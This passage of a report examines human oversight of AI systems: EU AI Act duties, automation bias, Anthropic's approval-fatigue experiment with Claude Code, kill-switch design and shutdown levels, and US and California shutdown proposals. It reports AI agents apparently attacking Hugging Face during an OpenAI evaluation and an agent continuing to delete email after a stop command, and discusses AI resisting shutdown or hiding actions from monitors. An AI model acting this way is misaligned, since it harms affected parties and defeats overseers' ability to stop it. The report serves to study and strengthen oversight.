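Published results on filtering written answers are a poor guide to how well a filter will work on actions such as payments, so an operator who wants to filter payments has to test the filter on payments. Software can cut off a written answer partway through, but it cannot stop a bank transfer halfway, so the filter has to finish before the transfer is sent, and all of its computing time becomes delay. The evidence of harm also often lies outside anything the filter can read. Instructions for making a weapon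 look dangerous on the page, but a good forged invoice looks exactly like a real one, and no amount of training on invoices will show whether the supplier has changed banks.

Turner reports that the NCSC advises adding classifiers, automated provers and other technical controls where the safeguards inside the model leave more risk than the organisation will accept. These controls fail for different reasons, so there is good reason to use several. A filter may pass a forged invoice because it is well written, but payment software can still look up the account number and find that no employee has confirmed it.

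## Whether the human operator can intervene in time

Automatic limits block some actions and leave others for a person to decide, such as the manager who approves large transfers or the clerk who reviews held payments. For AI systems that can seriously affect people's safety or rights, the EU AI Act requires providers and operators to arrange for such an overseer. Only experiments can show whether overseers prevent harm, and many of the results are discouraging.

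### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including decisions about employment, credit, education and the administration of justice. Annex I covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices. An agent that pays a company's suppliers probably falls outside both, but a system that rates people applying for loans is high-risk.

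Article 14 concerns the design of the system, which is the provider's job. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
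- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

A loan officer needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad rating and a working way to overrule it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the operator to take. A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

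Article 26 requires operators, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

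These duties do not apply yet. The Annex III obligations were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The new dates for operators are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires the person overseeing a system to be able to override it, not just to be present. The Commission took the same view in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It said that adding a reviewer does not take a system out of that class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. This ability is hard to check. A regulator can see that a bank appointed and trained a loan officer, but it cannot easily see whether she would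 recognise a wrong rating.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is especially hard to enforce. It also finds that the Act's focus on providers neglects how the system's design and the context of its use cause the bias. For example, when a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications, the provider can put a warning in the manual, but the bank decides how long the loan officer has to review each application.

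### Why monitoring is difficult

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine. The person cannot repeat the machine's calculations in real time, and so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Designers also leave people whatever they could not automate, which is often the hardest part of the work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), applies her argument to present-day systems.

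The longer people watch for rare events, the fewer they notice, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A clerk who has checked 200 good payments in a row expects the next one to be good too, and looks at it less carefully.

Even a fully alert operator can be affected by automation bias, accepting an output because a machine produced it and no longer looking for evidence against it. TechDispatch reports that people often follow a system's recommendation even when it conflicts with their training or with other information, and that time pressure can make this worse. For example, a loan officer who has already seen the words "low risk" may not ask why the applicant's income halved last year, though she might have asked if she had read the application first.

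Operators also lose skills they do not practise, yet they have to take over when the task is most difficult. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice on the speed sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots had to fly by hand. They failed to recognise and correct a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots lacked adequate training for such a situation without automated assistance. They needed practice in manual flying. A warning about automation bias would not have helped them, because the automation had already switched off.

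### The overseer as a detector

An operator can measure the effect of these lapses by tracking how often the overseer misses an error and how often she raises a false alarm, just as it would for an automatic check. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The overseer catches 70 per cent of the wrong outputs and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the 9,900 correct ones. She therefore raises 70 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 12 per cent of her alarms are real, and she misses 30 wrong outputs.

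An overseer who is mistaken about seven alarms out of eight may start to raise fewer, especially if colleagues complain about delays. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates this change from a change in ability. The simplest version assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion and that the overseer raises an alarm above a certain threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, of the same width but centred higher, for wrong ones. The distance between the two centres measures the overseer's ability. In the example it is about 2.17 standard deviations. If her ability stays the same and only her threshold changes, the results are as follows:

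| False alarms per 100 correct outputs | Wrong outputs caught, of 100 | False alarms in total | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 5 | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| 1 | 44 | 99 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 10 | 64% |

With the highest threshold, in the bottom row, the overseer misses 82 of the 100 errors, but most of her alarms are real and she rarely delays anyone. A manager who judges overseers by their false alarms will rate her best at this threshold, and will therefore push overseers towards missing more errors.

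A more accurate AI system makes the overseer's work harder. If only ten of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, the original overseer catches seven and still raises about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 72 is real. Bauer makes the general point that the ability to override decays when the system is good. The better system is still worth having, because even if the overseer stopped checking, only ten errors would get through, compared with thirty under the worse system with her help. This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful, and it would be misleading if the ten that remain were the most serious.

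### Experiments with AI recommendations

Doctors have taken part in many of the experiments, because researchers can give them cases with known answers. TechDispatch describes a study in which 27 radiologists each assessed 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience. In another study, which Bauer cites, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with assistance. That share does not show whether they made more or fewer errors overall with the AI system than without it.

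Explaining the recommendation may not solve the problem. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, some received wrong recommendations with brief, easily understood explanations, and their choices became significantly less accurate. TechDispatch also cites research in which well-designed explanations reduced over-reliance, particularly when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and people had something to gain from being right. The results may differ because an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. A loan officer can check "Income has halved since 2024" against a document, but "the applicant's profile is favourable" only repeats the rating.

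Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that Vaccaro and colleagues compared results across more than a hundred experiments and found that combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Adding people lowered performance when the AI system was better than the people, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone.

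This result is weaker evidence against oversight than it may seem. Suppose an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time, a person 80 per cent, and the two together 86 per cent. The combination is worse than the AI system but better than the person, so it is an improvement only if the person would otherwise decide alone. Overall performance also counts every error equally. An overseer who wrongly overrules several good loan decisions may lower the average but still be worth employing if they stop one ruinous payment.

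Some overseers notice a problem but have little reason to act on it. TechDispatch summarises experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some participants decided without AI recommendations, while others received recommendations either from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

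More attentive overseers might not change that result. An unfair recommendation may suit the employer, so resisting it can mean working against the company. A clerk who catches a forged invoice doesn't face this conflict, because her employer also wants to stop it. An operator therefore can't assume that people who are good at catching fraud will also protect rejected applicants.

### Taking over a moving machine

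A driver who supervises an automated car may have only seconds to act. Some designs rely on the car to hand over control when it meets a situation it cannot handle, but the car may not recognise such a situation. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, so it could not warn its driver, who died in the crash.

The driver may also be unprepared. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to investigators, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber as well, because its system did too little to keep the driver attentive.

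The braking example in the previous section allowed the driver 2.7 seconds to respond, or 54 metres at 72 km/h. If she takes five seconds because she first has to look up from a phone and work out what is happening, the car travels 100 metres. Designers should set the warning distance to allow for slow and distracted drivers, not just the average driver, because many drivers are slower than average. But earlier warnings bring more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore the warnings.

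### Approving an agent's actions

Programmers face a similar problem with permission requests from AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was designed to ask its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent.

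A high approval rate does not prove carelessness. If 99 per cent of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of them. TechDispatch reports that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Likewise, this shows a problem only if more than 5 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. Measuring the quality of review requires cases that the tester knows are bad.

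Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more earlier requests, which is consistent with vigilance decline.

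Anthropic also gave the 1,053 commands to an automatic classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers blocked only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. If the software had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the result to justify making the classifier the default for many users. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, and a programmer responsible for a live database may look more carefully. The comparison reports only how many dangerous commands each side caught, not how many safe ones it wrongly blocked. Still, the testers caught very few of the dangerous commands, even though Anthropic had chosen them to be clearly dangerous. Even if real users did three times as well, they would miss more than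 half.

Many users turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Experienced users are more likely to let the agent work on its own, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an earlier Anthropic study. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with about 5 per cent for new users.

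Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In effect, experienced users replace required approval with a veto, which suits edits that are easy to undo but offers little protection against a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

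A veto also requires somebody to be watching. The median work step lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent took more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. The interruptions also do not measure how much harm users prevented, because users often interrupted for other reasons. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

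### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

If overseers miss so much, requiring them could make matters worse, as Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Wilson and colleagues discuss. Governments allow agencies to use algorithms for serious decisions on condition that a person oversees them. These policies assume, without testing it, that people can do this effectively. The overseer then reassures the public without improving the decisions, so an agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency can avoid responsibility by blaming the overseer.

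In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) made a related criticism of EU policy before the AI Act existed. She argued that policymakers relied on human control even though research had already shown its shortcomings. She warned that once the law builds its procedures around human oversight, it becomes harder to question whether oversight works.

Wilson and colleagues add that the law can encourage token oversight. Some rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to describe a person as taking part, however little she does. Regulators have tried to prevent this. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says human input must be meaningful, and under the Commission's draft guidelines, a reviewer who cannot overturn the output does not count.

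The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, fits Green's description well. Software compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients reported, and issued debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. According to TechDispatch, the employees had the knowledge and formal power to overrule the system.

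Robodebt shows that a harmful system can have nominal oversight, but Green's argument also requires that the oversight rule led the agency to use a system it would otherwise have rejected. If the agency would have used the same software without review, weak oversight made the outcome worse only by giving people false confidence. Testing whether the rule had this effect requires evidence about why agencies adopt their systems, which experiments on reviewers cannot provide.

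The AI Act also requires more than oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the other requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 intends oversight particularly for risks that remain after providers have met those requirements. This answers Green's objection only if regulators enforce the other requirements strictly. His objection applies in full if they accept an inaccurate system because a person will check its output.

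### What makes oversight more effective

Researchers who study how to design oversight accept that it often fails, but argue that many failures have causes an organisation can change. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three levels of ambition for the overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, or working with it so well that they do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' results for decision tasks count mainly against the third. A clerk who slows down payments but catches a €40,000 forgery prevents harm without meeting that third standard.

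#### Authority and time

An overseer needs to be free in practice to disagree with the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. TechDispatch therefore recommends that employers ensure overseers can overrule the system without fear of consequences. Overseers also have a reason to accept a rating if accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes of paperwork, so one practical step is to stop requiring a written justification only from those who disagree.

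How long a decision takes depends on what the person has to judge. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. An operator can measure how long a careful review takes and limit the number of cases accordingly, or hold the action until the review is complete.

#### Training and the order of work

TechDispatch recommends showing overseers examples of the system's failures during training, and cites research in which direct experience of failures reduced automation bias. It also suggests that overseers record their own judgment before they see the system's. A radiologist who has already marked a suspicious shadow will notice if the AI system ignores it. Assessing every case from scratch takes longer, so this method suits decisions that can wait.

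A second reviewer can help if the two work independently. If each misses 30 per cent of a face-recognition system's false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 per cent will get past both. But both see the same photograph and perhaps the same high match score, so they may well make the same mistakes. If they always do, the second reviewer will catch no false matches that the first missed. Hiding the score and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer makes shared mistakes less likely.

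#### Fewer alerts and easier interventions

An automatic filter can reduce the number of cases the overseer has to review. Suppose it selects 600 of the 10,000 outputs, including 90 of the 100 wrong ones. With the same error rates as before, the overseer catches 63 errors and raises about 26 false alarms, so roughly 70 per cent of her alarms are correct instead of 12 per cent. She catches seven fewer errors than before because the filter missed ten. But in the same working hours, she can spend almost seventeen times as long on each case. If the extra time lets her catch more than 78 per cent of the errors she sees, she will catch more in total than when she reviewed everything.

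Claude Code's automatic mode works in a similar way. It sends most decisions to the classifier and returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, so the user sees a request when there is already some sign of trouble. But Anthropic says that the classifier does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

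People also seem to review larger decisions more critically. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, but only 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. They surely reject some plans because of taste rather than danger, but a person can judge a plan to "delete the old customer table after copying it" more easily than the fortieth of sixty separate commands.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that users should not have to monitor an AI system in detail or correct it routinely. If they have to, the organisation should replace or reconfigure the system. Intervention should be an exception, and the system should offer several ways to intervene. For example, the driver of a self-parking car could pause it while children walk past, take over the steering for a moment, or tell it to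 keep a greater distance from a tree. Each change is temporary, so the driver does not have to remember to switch back. An overseer who can make a small correction without ending the task has less reason to hesitate.

#### Oversight of many decisions at once

Some kinds of harm become visible only across many decisions. A loan officer may see nothing wrong with any one rejection, even though the system rejects applicants from one district twice as often as similar applicants elsewhere. *Keeping an Eye on AI* therefore adds "systemic" oversight, in which developers or other specialists review results over days or weeks and then retrain the system or change how people use it. This can prevent further unfair rejections, but it comes too late for the applicants whose rejections revealed the pattern. A further layer of oversight checks that the organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations.

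#### Seeded test errors

An operator can plant errors to find out whether its overseers catch them. Anthropic did this once per tester in its experiment, and a company could do it continuously. For the paying agent, the company might add forged invoices to the clerk's queue and make sure that the bank software never pays them. If the clerk catches 70 out of 100, the company can estimate that she catches 70 per cent of forged invoices, give or take nine percentage points.

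Planted errors also make real ones less surprising. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 10,000 outputs and the company adds ninety more. The overseer then has about a hundred to find, and about 12 per cent of her alarms are justified instead of little more than 1 per cent. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones. If every fake invoice has the same spelling mistake, the clerk will learn to look for that mistake, and the test will overstate how much real fraud she catches.

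Measuring the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would also help to settle whether Green's objection holds in a particular case. A bank has evidence that its oversight works if its loan officers catch most of the planted errors. If they catch 14 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the bank cannot count their approval as a serious safeguard, and it has to limit what the system can do without them or stop using it for those decisions.

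## Pausing, overriding and shutting down a system

An overseer who notices a harmful action still needs a way to stop it. A pause holds the system where it is so that it can resume later. An override replaces one decision while the system keeps running, and a shutdown ends its operation. If the paying agent prepares a transfer to a forged account, the clerk can pause the agent while she calls the supplier, cancel that one transfer, or switch the agent off.

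Lawmakers and journalists usually call a mechanism for shutting down an AI system a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares it with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Unlike a refinery, which stays in one place, an AI agent may run in many copies on machines that belong to several companies, and the instructions it has sent can take effect after it stops.

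### The steps of a shutdown

Suppose the company learns that its payment agent has been sending money to forged accounts. Its staff must find every running copy of the agent, choose where to cut it off, do so, confirm that it worked, and safely resume payments.

Finding the copies can be harder than stopping them. The company may have started twelve to work through the invoices in parallel, and a scheduling program may start another every hour. If each copy has a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the company's records, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve appear is about 54 per cent. With a hundred copies, it is below 1 per cent. A register of agents, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends for checking identities, can therefore also help find copies in an emergency.

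People can then intervene at several levels, from the chips to the software through which the agent acts. Feldgoise and colleagues note that each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical means to carry out a stop, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. For the paying agent, the main levels are roughly these:

| Level | Example of a stop | Who can usually do it | What may continue |
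|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process | End the program that runs the agent | Operator | Other copies, and any program that restarts them |
| Credentials | Revoke the agent's keys to the bank and mail server | Operator, or the service that issued the keys | The agent itself, with any access it still has |
| Network | Block the agent's connections | Operator or hosting company | Work on the local machine |
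| Model service | Stop the model answering the agent's requests | Provider | Ordinary programs the agent has already started |
| Chips | Disconnect a chip or a data centre | Owner of the data centre | Copies on other hardware |

Stops at the same level can be narrow or broad. A network administrator can block one address or many, and the owner of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building, which would also stop every other customer's work there. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a similar choice in Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, but buyers should test that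 claim before relying on it.

The right level for a stop depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model over the internet, the provider can block that account without affecting other users. If an agent has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge, Feldgoise and colleagues expect that people may need several broad stops at once, and that the owners of those stops will have to coordinate them. The researchers want officials to establish where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive effective stop is, who owns it, how to contact that owner, and how to verify the result. Contact details matter because even a stop that takes one second to carry out is delayed by forty minutes if an official needs that long to reach the hosting company's night staff.

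In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. An authority could then stop chips it cannot find by declining to renew their licences. The chips could keep running until their current licences expired, which would take up to a day if licences lasted 24 hours. Chips already sold without the licence requirement could not be stopped this way.

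Confirmation that an agent has stopped has to come from outside the agent. An agent may keep running after it is sent a stop command, as OpenClaw did when it went on deleting the Meta director's email. The company should check with the bank that no new payment requests are arriving, and with the provider that the agent's account has stopped calling the model.

Recovery starts with preserving the evidence. If staff wipe the agent's machine, they may lose the only record of whom it paid. Before restarting the agent, they also need to find the cause and perhaps return to an earlier version of the model. Otherwise, the agent could pay the same forged invoices again.

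### What a shutdown leaves in place

Stopping an agent does not cancel instructions it has already sent. Suppose an agent places fifty transfers in a bank's queue at 10:00, each with a one-hour hold, and a clerk ends the agent's process at 10:20. The bank will still send all fifty at 11:00, because its software acts on queued orders whether or not the agent is running. Somebody has to cancel them at the bank, but the only list of them may have been in the agent's memory and lost when the process ended. It is safer to freeze payments at the bank before stopping the agent. Emails, purchase orders and programs that the agent has scheduled for the night likewise need to be frozen before it is stopped.

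Shutting down some AI systems is dangerous, and in a hospital there may be no safe state to leave them in. For example, an AI system might adjust the flow of a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. If a shutdown also stops the pump, the pressure may collapse within minutes. If the pump continues at its last rate, that rate may become wrong as the patient's needs change. A nurse can take over one pump, but a ward with three nurses couldn't manage if a shutdown affected forty pumps at once.

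Power grids have a similar problem, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. If the AI system that sets the output of power stations shuts down while evening demand is rising by 100 megawatts a minute, and the stations hold their last settings, the shortfall after ten minutes is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Grids have reserves and other automatic controls to cover such gaps, but if these are not enough, equipment disconnects to prevent damage and some customers lose power. A shutdown is therefore safe only if the grid operator has a simpler controller or trained staff ready to take over, and has practised the handover.

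Nobody can recall model weights once a provider has published them. The provider can shut down its own service, but downloaded copies will still work on computers owned by people it does not know. Each owner can stop only their own copies, so nobody can shut down every copy. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights. The provider's last reliable chance to prevent harm from published weights is before it publishes them.

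### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, fast trading software did serious damage to the firm Knight Capital while people looked for the fault. AI systems pose the same timing problem, although this software was not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the sequence of events in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight used eight servers to send customers' share orders to the market. Before 1 August 2012, its staff installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. The function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once they added up to the full amount, but an earlier change had disconnected it from the running count. When trading opened, the eighth server kept sending orders.

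In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. This left the firm holding roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing roughly $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Stopping the software did not remove these positions, and Knight lost more than $460 million on them.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Because staff had not located the fault, they later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too.

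An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that would block orders. If the positions, which totalled $6.65 billion, had built up at a steady pace, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, and the account would have passed its limit in less than one second, faster than any person could have intervened.

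SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, already required such limits. A broker with direct market access must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. Both kinds are necessary. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably have let them through, while a threshold on the total would have stopped them. The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule, and the firm paid $12 million to settle. The rule had been in force for about a year before the losses, but Knight still lacked a working control.

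### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the delay lasted days. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and contemporary news reports give this sequence:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | AI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| About 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |
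| 21 | OpenAI discloses its finding |

OpenAI identified its agents about a week after the attack ended. It was running them itself and could presumably have stopped them at any time if it had known what they were doing. Until about 20 July, no government official could have known which company to order to stop them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the US government order shutdowns. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face incident, but it is less clear whether the bill's text does so.

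The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The Act applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliated companies' revenue counts towards that sum. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

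A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill also lists graduated measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring this graduated framework, although Lieu's office says the Act would establish it. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

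After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government direct access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm its compliance, which officials would then verify.

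The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company earning $500 million a year from a system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would far exceed the revenue from keeping it running. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, which is more than the fine. The Secretary could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

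The emergency power applies only once the Secretary determines that an incident "has occurred". For an incident defined by ten deaths or $100 million in damage, an order would come too late to prevent the first harm. Other covered incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. These can occur before any such harm, when an order could still prevent it.

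#### Whether the Act would have covered the July incident

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons for doubt: the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The second doubt is weaker. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. The bill applies the third-party condition to the company, but defines a covered technology only by the cost of its computing power. OpenAI could therefore qualify through a product it sells and have to keep a switch for its unreleased models too. A stricter reading would apply the availability and revenue conditions to each model separately. But this would exclude nearly every new model until the following year, since a model released in 2026 had no revenue in 2025. That can hardly be the intention.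 The Secretary could settle the question, because the bill lets the department update both definitions by rule.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle, because a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents arguably left that environment when they reached Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI said the incident occurred during an internal evaluation. A court could decide that the exclusion covers everything an agent does during a test, or only what it does inside the test environment. On the first reading, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident within 15 days, and the Secretary could not have ordered a shutdown. The duty to maintain a switch would still have applied.

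The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, before either company had disclosed the attack, which may explain the poor fit. Some exclusion for tests makes sense. Without one, companies could have to report to the government every time a test caught a model concealing something, which would give them a reason to test less. Congress could still avoid discouraging tests if it ended the exclusion as soon as an agent affects a system outside the test. The Secretary could not easily make that change by rule, because the power to update definitions does not mention covered incidents.

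As of 26 November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January.

### Other proposals for a shutdown power

Republican Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported on 17 September that the Senate had blocked the request. A single objection can block such a request, so the result is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote on the bill.

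The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House and Senate versions have both gone to committee and neither has become law. The UK government has rejected an amendment that would have created a shutdown power.

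California's proposal is more detailed, but it is not yet a bill. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the recommendations in November. They appear in a report that state officials prepared with outside experts. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language account, *California Moves to Wrest the AI Off Button from Companies*, these protocols would involve cloud providers and include halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would check periodically that models could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

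The developer would have to act first. The state could step in if the developer failed or refused to act and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's order would take effect at once. The order would have to be the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the state would withdraw it once the danger had passed.

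This trigger is more preventive than the federal bill's because officials would not have to wait for an incident. Since the protocols cover training, the plan also seems better suited to harm that starts inside a laboratory. It would probably not have stopped the July attack, which ended a week before OpenAI learned of its own part in it. California wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. These deadlines would help with a longer incident, but only once the company had noticed it.

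The recommendations are not binding. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and that governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". As introduced, a rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. That could prevent California from enacting the shorter deadlines even if it kept the shutdown power.

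### Objections to a government shutdown power

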